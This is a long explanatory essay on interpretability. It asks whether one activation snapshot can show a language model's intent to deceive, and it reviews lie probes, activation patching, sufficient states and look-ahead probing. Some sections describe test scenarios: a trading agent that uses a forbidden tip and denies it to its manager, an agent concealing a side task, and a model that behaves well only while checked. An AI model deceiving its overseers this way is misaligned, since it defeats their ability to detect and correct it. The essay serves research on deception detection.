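# Does a Single Snapshot of Internal State Suffice to Judge an AI System's Intentions?

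## What is a snapshot of a model's internal state, and what would it be used to judge?

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time. To judge whether such a program is deceiving people, researchers can examine what it writes or the numbers it computes while writing. The text alone may not be enough. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model might produce harmless-looking output while its internal reasoning is not harmless. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally, have therefore begun to read the numbers. They often read only a *snapshot*, such as the numbers in one layer of the network at one word of the text. The question is whether a snapshot is enough to judge what the system intends.

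### How a transformer runs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for people outside the field, describes how they process text. The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*.

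Each layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network. Each output is added to a running total called the *residual stream*. Every token position has its own residual stream. An output stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite.

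The MLP processes each position separately. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of the information from those positions. Because attention never uses later tokens, the activation of the tenth token at layer 20 can depend only on the first ten tokens and the layers up to 20.

After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The next run depends only on the model's weights and the token sequence so far, which together make up the *full state*. In practice, the software also stores the keys and values, which are vectors that attention needs, but only to avoid recomputing them from the text. An ordinary transformer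 has no separate memory that could hold a plan between runs.

### The grid of layers and tokens

Unless stated otherwise, a snapshot here means a single activation. A model has one activation for each token at each layer, so its activations form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers stacked upwards. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens fills 80,000 cells, each containing 8,192 numbers.

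One cell is also the input to the best-studied detectors, according to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper on catching false statements by AI agents. A reading can instead cover a column, which includes every layer at one token and shows how the processing of that token develops with depth, or a row, which includes one layer across the text and shows where in the text something appears. It can also span multiple layers and tokens, up to the entire grid. The largest detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues built uses six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, at all the tokens of the last exchange between user and assistant.

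Researchers can take a series of grids over time instead of a single one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also study agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools. They score the agent after each step and check whether the score crosses a threshold.

Because attention never uses later tokens, appending a token leaves the existing columns unchanged and adds one on the right, so a later grid contains the earlier one. This holds only if nobody edits the text. For two of the model families that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the standard chat format deletes earlier reasoning before the next turn, and the software must then recompute the columns after the deletion. A detector that uses only the newest grid has no access to the deleted part.

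### Reading and testing what a cell holds

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property from activations. For a lie probe, they might collect activations from a thousand true answers and a thousand false ones, then fit a formula that separates the two sets. If the formula is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, the probe is *linear*. Simple probes are safer because a complicated one can itself compute the property from partial information, in which case its success reveals little about the model.

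Researchers usually grade detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

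Someone also has to choose a threshold score above which the probe raises an alarm. At 0.5, this imaginary probe catches two of the three deceptive replies and wrongly flags one honest reply in three, a *false-positive rate* of 33%. At 0.65, it catches the same two and flags no honest replies. Real probes can do better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, their probe catches 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. But if deception were rare, most alarms would still be false. If one reply in ten thousand were deceptive, a million replies would contain about a hundred deceptive ones, and that threshold would produce roughly ten thousand false alarms.

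A *feature* is a direction or unit in activation space that responds to one recognisable concept. The standard example is the refusal direction, which is computed by subtracting a model's average activation on requests it complies with from its average activation on requests it refuses. Pushing activations along this direction makes the model refuse more, and pushing them the opposite way makes it refuse less. Barez and colleagues caution that being able to steer refusal this way does not show that the direction is the only place where the model represents refusal, or even the main one.

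*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations cause a model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then checking how the output changes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They take the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copy it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model now answers "Paris", so that one activation held enough of what distinguishes the two landmarks to change the answer.

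A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the output may change only when two sites are patched together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss in idealised networks. For the simplest kind of connection between sites, this method cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the class of interactions studied when there are two sites, and 71% when there are five.

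### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the activation, but not whether the model *uses* it. Even in models simple enough to check, a property can be decodable without being used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close brackets in strings such as ([{}]). A probe could recover the nesting depth fairly well from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), yet deleting the depth direction did not lower accuracy. The networks relied instead on a single attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener. Cutting that link lowered accuracy on widely spaced pairs by about 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it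 by about one.

Further tests by Sharma and colleagues, though, indicated that the decodable directions help determine where attention goes, so it would be too strong to call depth "unused". These networks had only two layers and one attention head each, which makes them far simpler than a chatbot.

The same gap appears in a working lie probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Google's Gemma-2-9B when it was told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They took the activation at layer 20 on the last token of the prompt and split it into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Then they ranked the features twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top entries of the two rankings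 overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting a set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting a random set flipped 1%. Much of what the probe detected seems to be a by-product that has little effect on the model's answers.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some places in the middle layers changes the count, even though probes can recover little about the count there.

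A probe that detects only a by-product of deception may still work as an alarm, just as smoke detectors work by detecting a by-product of fire. Barez and colleagues reason similarly when they defend probes as safety filters, which only have to flag danger. Their survey also lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing. The two positions are compatible because a by-product can be a good signal in the situations that supplied the training data and vanish in new ones. It also reveals little about why the model did what it did, which is what a claim about intention concerns.

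### What there is to judge

Several research groups use a test in which a model plays a trading agent. The model receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use, and if it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. If the model answers that it relied on public market data, a detector applied to this reply could be responding to any of several things.

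It could be the *topic*, since the conversation is about insider trading and concealment, as a newspaper report on a fraud trial might be. It could be a *belief* that the statement the model is making is false. It could be a *plan*, meaning that the model represents the excuse about market data before the excuse appears, and that this representation causes the excuse and shapes the words leading to it. Plans can be harmless, and a model may need one to write a rhyming poem. It could be a *goal*, an outcome that the behaviour serves. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, distinguishes goals that a prompt supplies, such as making money for this firm, from high-level goals that stay stable across contexts, and regards the stable goals as the ones that matter.

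To have an *intention to deceive*, the model would have to deny the tip because the manager will then believe something false, and because that false belief serves a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates how demanding this condition is with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be fooling its owner, or it may merely have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see whether it changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without any aim concerning what Alice believes. For the trading agent, the corresponding test would be whether it still denies the tip when it has reason to think the manager has already seen it. A claim about intention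 is therefore partly a claim about what the model would do in other situations, which is awkward for a method that examines only the present one.

Smith and colleagues and Apollo Research both use a working definition of *strategic deception* as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to reach some outcome. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception without reference to intent, by whether a system causes others to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. On that definition, behaviour and its effects could settle most cases, and there would be less reason to examine a system's internal state. Researchers examine it because they suspect that a capable model might behave well for as long as people are checking.

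Because intent is so hard to establish, Hollinsworth and colleagues study a narrower category, the *knowing falsehood*, which is a statement the model makes while believing it false. Even a true statement counts if the model mistakenly believes it false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as a tool result that the model then misreports. The model may give a different answer once the experimenters remove the source of pressure. Or its training may be known to have instilled the belief. Philosophers dispute what a belief would be in a network, and whether it needs an inner representation at all.

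A knowing falsehood does not establish strategic deception, as a case from Smith and colleagues shows. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a prompt saying that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and that the reply must be a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained, in the same reply, that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would flag the wrong letter, but a system trying to plant a false belief does not normally admit it straight away. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had been trained both to refuse such requests and to follow formatting instructions, and that its reply was a compromise between the two. They leave open the possibility that it was attempting a deception and could not suppress its habit of adding disclaimers.

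Conversely, people can mislead with true statements, and presumably models can too. Follow-up questions make this somewhat harder, provided they are about what is being concealed. An agent that has quietly worked on a side task may have said nothing false, but it cannot answer "No" to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" without lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues insert this question after every tool call in one set of their tests.

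### Three ways a snapshot can fail

If the trading agent is about to deceive its manager and a probe at one cell finds nothing, one explanation is that *the information is elsewhere* in the network, at another layer, at another token, or spread over several. Reading more of the grid can solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues found a sharp boundary of this kind in the bracket networks. They fed a network corrupted input and patched in the correct activation at the closing bracket. Patching just before the last layer's attention step repaired none of the errors, while patching just after it repaired all of them. A snapshot of the closing bracket taken just before that step would therefore have missed the relevant information.

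The information may also not exist yet. Suppose the manager has asked, the model has written nothing, and it has a 60% chance of beginning its reply with a denial and a 40% chance of beginning with a confession. A random draw will decide between them. Two copies of the model with identical grids can therefore give different replies, and someone who read every cell would learn at most the odds. They would need a later reading to find out which reply the model gives.

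The remaining possibility is that no common internal state encodes it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) calls such a property tacit. Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its opponents may notice that it often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece steps aside to open a line for another. The pattern is real and helps predict its play, but the program need not contain a "discovered attack" variable, because the search may arrive at each instance for reasons specific to that position. If a model's deceptions were like this, the grid would contain every number that produced them, but a probe trained on some of them could still fail on the next. Smith and colleagues do not find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but offer it as proof that such systems are possible.

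When a probe finds no deception, any of these could be the reason, or the probe may simply be poor. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. Telling the cases apart takes further experiments. If a wider reading at the same moment finds the deception, the information was outside what the first probe read. If a probe given the whole grid finds it only later in the text, it probably did not exist earlier. A tacit property is the hardest to demonstrate, because the evidence for it is a series of detectors that each work on the deceptions they were trained on but fail on others, and a better detector could always overturn that conclusion.

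## How much of a model's state does one activation vector hold?

Statisticians call a summary of the past *sufficient* if, once someone knows it, the rest of the past cannot improve any prediction about the future. For a language model that has processed $t$ tokens, a *sufficient state* is a quantity $s_t$, computed from those tokens, for which

$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid s_t) = P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

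*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition and traces it to control theory in the 1960s. Both sides of the equation cover the whole continuation, because a quantity can give the right probabilities for the next token and still lack something that matters ten tokens later. For example, when the manager asks the trading agent about its tip, the reply may well begin with "I" whether it is a denial or a confession.

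The token sequence itself is enough to determine the probabilities of a language model's next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a system whose next step depends only on its present state, and takes that state to be the tokens in its context window, the longest stretch of text it can process. A toy model with two possible tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so the paper can list every transition probability in a 14-by-14 table. For GPT-3, the table would have roughly $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, which then has no further direct influence.

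The entries in this table are probabilities, so even the full state fixes only the odds of each reply. Those odds also depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and very slightly on the numerical precision of the arithmetic. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, in two 16-bit number formats. The activations differed by less than 1.3% at every layer, and both formats produced the same first token for each of the 100 prompts. Differences that small can still change a later token if two candidates are nearly tied.

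### One layer, every position

A row of the grid is a smaller candidate for a sufficient state. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the vectors in any one row determine the probabilities of the next token, and calls this the *residual Markov property*. The proof relies on the fact that each layer uses only the vectors from the layer below and its own fixed weights. Row 20 therefore determines row 21, which determines row 22, and so on up to the final vector, which the model converts into probabilities.

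They checked this by patching whole rows. They ran one prompt asking for the capital of Australia and another asking what language people speak in France, then replaced the second prompt's row with the first's and let the run continue. SmolLM2-135M answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers was patched, with exactly the same probabilities as in the unpatched Australia run. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result at all 24 layers. If the proof is right, this result was guaranteed, so the experiment mostly checks that the code matches the theory.

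One position's vector is not enough because of attention. Leaving out a final reweighting, an attention head at position $p$ adds

$$\sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj} V_j$$

where $V_j$ is a value vector computed from the activation at position $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{pj}$ depend on the keys of all those positions. Someone who has only the vector at position $p$ can compute one of the value vectors in this sum and none of the others, so they cannot work out what the next layer will do. The top of the network is an exception. After the last layer no attention step remains, and the final vector of the last token fixes the next-token probabilities on its own.

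The property covers only the next token, so a row above the input need not determine the rest of the continuation. Suppose someone has row 20, and the software draws a token and appends it. In layers 1 to 20, the new token's attention reads keys and values that the earlier positions computed below row 20. Running the network forward from row 20 produces the keys and values for layer 21 and upwards, but not the lower ones. Two texts that happened to share row 20 would give identical probabilities for the next token but could diverge on the one after. The bottom row does not have this limit, because it is the token sequence in vector form.

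Models in which some layers attend only to a recent window of text are a smaller exception. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers work this way, and their keys also depend on a token's place in the window. When Qasim and colleagues ignored that dependence and recomputed everything from the vectors, the model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance.

### One vector can identify the whole prompt

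Two different texts almost certainly do not share a row, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves the stronger result that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last token alone. For a given pair of prompts, the distance between the two vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random starting point has zero probability of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, then shows that training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the thin set.

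They also searched 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, for collisions and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

In exact arithmetic, the last token's vector is a sufficient state because it identifies one prompt, and the prompt and the weights determine everything else. Formally, then, the vector holds all of the model's state, but this is little help to someone with a probe. A checksum also identifies a file, but anyone who has only the checksum must try candidate files until one matches. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts needs the vectors of every position at one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens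 at each position until the computed vector matches the observed one. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors of every position at one layer, and likewise describes the difficulty as computing the one correct prompt.

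Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true in a narrow sense for facts about the prompt, but it is too strong a claim for intentions. The vector determines what the model will compute at later layers only in the sense that someone could identify the prompt from it and rerun the model. A probe that did this would be predicting the model's behaviour by simulation, which it could do just as well from the text of the prompt.

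Numerical precision also limits how finely a vector can separate prompts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the model encodes position, some pairs of different texts produce last-token vectors that get arbitrarily close as the texts grow. The main case is a long text and the same text with its last token repeated. At some length, the difference becomes too small for a 16-bit number to express. The paper also reports a failure of this type in Google's Gemini 1.5. When given a long run of ones with a zero at the end and asked for the last digit, the model began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. These results are compatible with the absence of collisions, because vectors can always differ in exact arithmetic and still be too close for the model to respond differently. Nikolaou and colleagues also drew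 their prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, where long runs of a single digit are rare.

### What next-token training preserves

Training influences which information a network keeps in a form that a simple readout can extract. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can produce the same final vector after A as after B, even though the third letter depends on the first. It can still predict the third letter correctly, because attention can then retrieve the first letter from the first position.

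Teoh and colleagues point out that a transformer can use attention to look up any earlier token when it needs it, so ordinary training does not push it to compress the history into one vector. A recurrent network has to compress the history because it carries only a fixed-size state from word to word. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a real transformer would almost certainly have some difference between its vectors for A and B, but the training objective does not prevent that difference from being tiny.

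Hu and colleagues give a second example with four sentences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S, but each one on its own is equally likely to be A or B whichever letter came first. A vector could therefore give the right odds for every future position and still omit whether the sentence began with D or S. Someone who decoded the later letters one at a time would not notice the omission, because the first letter affects only whether they match.

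### Belief states in small networks

These examples show what a perfect predictor is free to discard. To find out what trained networks keep, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated data from hidden Markov models. Such a model is a machine with a few hidden states that moves between them at random and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can keep a running probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, and it is sufficient for predicting the machine's output. When a token $x$ arrives, the observer updates the belief $\eta$ to

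$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Row $i$, column $j$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their machines, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. The observer starts with a belief of one third for each state. With the probabilities Shai and colleagues used, a first A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A makes it about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B instead makes it about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Plotted in a triangle, the beliefs the observer can reach form a fractal.

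Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers in each activation, to predict the next token of this output. They fitted a linear map from its activations to the observer's beliefs, and the final layer's activation was enough to reproduce the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the 80% of the data left out of the fit, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

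Shai and colleagues got a different result with the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits, then their XOR (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), and repeats. An observer who joins partway through must also work out where the groups of three begin, which leads to 36 distinct belief states. No single layer of the trained network gave a good linear fit to these states, but the activations of all the layers joined end to end did.

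They then tested whether this joint readout might only reflect next-token predictions. For every pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the network's representations. The true distances between the beliefs explained most of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.95), while the distances between the corresponding next-token predictions explained much less (0.31). The network had kept information about the future beyond the next token, spread across its layers.

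That information can be missing from the last layer because the vector leaving that layer is used only to produce the probabilities of the next token. It isn't available to later tokens, since attention computes its keys and values from the vectors *entering* each layer. Suppose the observer knows where the groups begin and has just seen the first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was, so the first bit matters only for the token after next. A network can therefore erase the first bit near the top without making its predictions worse, as long as a copy remains lower down, where it is available to later tokens. The same would apply to a deceptive plan that had no effect on the next token.

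How far this generalises is uncertain. "No single layer" means that no *linear* map from a single layer worked. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The joint readout also had several times as many fitted parameters, and the shuffling and held-out tests were on Mess3. The machines had between three and five hidden states. The networks had to infer the state of an external machine, and a belief about that state differs from a goal, so a model might not store its own aims in the same form.

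### The same test in larger models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open models, the largest being Qwen3.5-9B. They put 20,000 tokens of a machine's output, letters such as "F Q V F Q", into the prompt and let the models pick up the pattern from there, without training them on it. Across 40 machines, linear probes reading a single layer recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, and the fit remained high in the layers above.

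In two of the four families of machines, next-token predictions do not determine the belief, and the activations held more information than those predictions could explain. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief represented at the last ten tokens with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, most reliably when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Later layers often restored the original prediction after edits in early layers.

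In these models one layer was enough, and information that the next token did not require often survived to late layers. A network can erase such information, but these networks mostly did not. That weakens the XOR result as evidence about large models, since it comes from one process in a network with 64 numbers per activation, compared with 4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B. But the XOR process was not among the 40, and Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well. They also leave open whether the extra information about the future affects anything the model does at later tokens.

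Readings are less accurate when the model is trained on something closer to ordinary prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller transformer on the text alone. Its best single layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49 for the belief about which direction was active, and picking the likeliest direction from that reading was right 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer with access to Gemma's own probabilities was right 76.2% of the time.

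Even this overstates how well the small model tracked the hidden variable's movements. Jerpelea trained a second model on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, which left no ring structure to learn. That model still reached a fit of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit seems to come from recognising the current direction in the recent words.

### A goal split between two places

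Suppose that a goal depends on two bits, $a$ and $b$, stored in different cells of the grid. Bit $a$ is a random coin flip, and the goal bit is $a$ XOR $b$, where 1 means "deceive" and 0 means "be honest". The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally likely.

| $a$ | $b$ | Goal bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that reads only cell $a$ can only guess the goal. Of the two cases with $a = 0$, one is honest and one is deceptive, and the same is true of $a = 1$. A probe that reads only cell $b$ also has to guess.

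A linear probe cannot fully separate the deceptive cases from the honest ones, even if it reads both cells. The probe computes a score $w_a a + w_b b + c$ and raises an alarm if the score is positive. Classifying the two deceptive cases correctly requires $w_b + c > 0$ and $w_a + c > 0$, which add up to $w_a + w_b + 2c > 0$. Classifying the two honest cases correctly requires $c \le 0$ and $w_a + w_b + c \le 0$, which add up to $w_a + w_b + 2c \le 0$ and so contradict the first sum. A well-placed threshold can get three of the four cases right, but the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

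A nonlinear probe can recover the goal bit by adding one term, the product of the two bits. The goal bit equals $a + b - 2ab$ in every row of the table.

The linear probe would still fail if both bits were in the same activation, since the algebra is the same. Reading more activations therefore helps only if the readout can combine them nonlinearly. Even if a nonlinear probe succeeded, the model itself might never have combined the two bits, since the probe does that itself. If a later layer computes the XOR and writes the result into the residual stream, a linear probe at that layer can read the goal from one cell. A linear readout of all the layers presumably worked for the Random-Random-XOR network because the network had already done the nonlinear computation.

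The example also depends on $a$ being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If $a$ were 1 in 90% of conversations, a probe reading only $b$ could output the opposite of $b$ and match the goal bit 90% of the time. Facts inside a real model are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, so if a goal were split between two places, each would usually carry some information about it.

### Why neighbouring layers mostly repeat each other

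Adjacent layers contain much the same information, because whatever a layer adds to the running total stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Reading every layer would therefore collect much of the same information repeatedly, even if information can be spread over depth.

A rough calculation shows how strong the overlap can be. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length in a direction unrelated to the others. The totals after layers 20 and 21 then have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{20/21}$, or about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. For layers 20 and 40, the similarity is $\sqrt{20/40}$, or about 0.71. Real layers are less regular, but the calculation suggests why a detector that can read only a few layers should space them out, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their six.

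A second, adjacent layer does provide the difference between the two totals, which is exactly what the upper layer added. A linear probe can compute this difference by giving the two layers opposite weights. That may reveal a small signal that the rest of the total would otherwise hide, or recover something the upper layer has just erased. Layers do erase things, as Jerpelea found after first nudging Gemma at a single layer. Later layers could undo the change, so Jerpelea ended up applying the nudge at every layer from 12 to 23.

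This redundancy applies only across layers, because the total at one token position includes information from another position only if attention has copied it there. Given this architecture, a second token should usually add more to a reading than an adjacent layer would. Only measurements on deception probes, discussed later, can show how much more.

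## Does reading future words from one activation show that the model has a plan?

A plan concerns words the model has not written yet, so one way to look for a plan is to check whether an activation already contains information about those words. In *look-ahead probing*, researchers record the activation at position $i$, note which token appears $k$ positions later, and train a probe to predict that token from the activation. At $k = 1$, the probe predicts the next token, which the network has to work out anyway. Larger values of $k$ test whether the activation also contains information about later tokens.

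The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because always guessing a comma or a common word like "the" is right fairly often. The simplest baseline, a *unigram* model, is based only on how frequent each token is. A *bigram* baseline also uses which tokens tend to follow which, so it can predict "York" after "New" without access to any neural network.

### The token after next

This line of work began with *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" must favour "New", and they wanted to know whether it also contains "York".

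"Future Lens" tested linear probes and a stronger method, which pasted the activation into a second run of GPT-J at the end of an artificial prompt. The prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to draw out the upcoming words. On 1,000 test positions from the Pile, a large collection of text, this method correctly identified the token after next more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a bigram baseline. It worked best in the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

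The 48% overstates what the activation contains by itself. The second run can use all of GPT-J's remaining layers, and it also receives the correct intervening tokens, so it might have to predict "York" only after being given "New". The linear probes had neither advantage. At layer 14, where the stronger method did best, they were correct about 25% of the time, not far above the bigram baseline.

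Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Among these, accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York", was slightly lower than overall, at 44%, so such names do not explain the result. But much of the success in reading future words seems to come from passages where the next few words are nearly fixed. The tests stopped at three tokens beyond the next one.

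### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network trained to predict the next token would hold information about later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that helps only with later tokens. With *breadcrumbs*, it computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later. A feature for New York City at the word "in" would be a breadcrumb, because it favours "New" immediately and "York" one step later.

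Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. Training measures the model's error at every position and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Let $\ell_j$ be the error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The adjustment follows the sum

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position to predict its own next token, while those with $j > i$ train it to compute information that later positions can use through attention. *Myopic training* removes the second group. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but the earlier ones are no longer trained to compute anything for them. The resulting increase in error, called the *myopia gap*, measures how much the model benefits from pre-caching.

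Wu and colleagues first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each step the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$, and must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer transformer learned to compute the sine of each number as it arrived, although that sine never matters for the current answer. A linear probe could read the sine after the first layer. This happened even with $p = 0.01$, when each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). Myopic networks failed at the task. With $p = 0.3$, their scaled error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for ordinary training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

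Ordinary language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use any earlier token. Access to earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training, and myopic training reduced that benefit by only about 6%, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of the benefit in a model of this size.

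Wu and colleagues also gave further training of both kinds to models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models lost more from the myopic kind. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Even the largest is much smaller than current models, so the result doesn't show how much pre-caching happens in those.

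Factors other than model size also matter. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap about six times the one for GPT-2. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well on both kinds of model, so the models apparently didn't need pre-caching for grammar. They did need it for a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

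Rofin and colleagues describe a third way that a feature with no immediate use can arise, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful in one place also runs in places where it is useless. In one of their toy tasks, the first half of the text is random and the second half repeats whichever tokens were most frequent in the first. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the random tokens, but a probe can find this information in the first half, partly because the network needs the same computation later. A probe could also find a concept in an activation because the network computes it everywhere.

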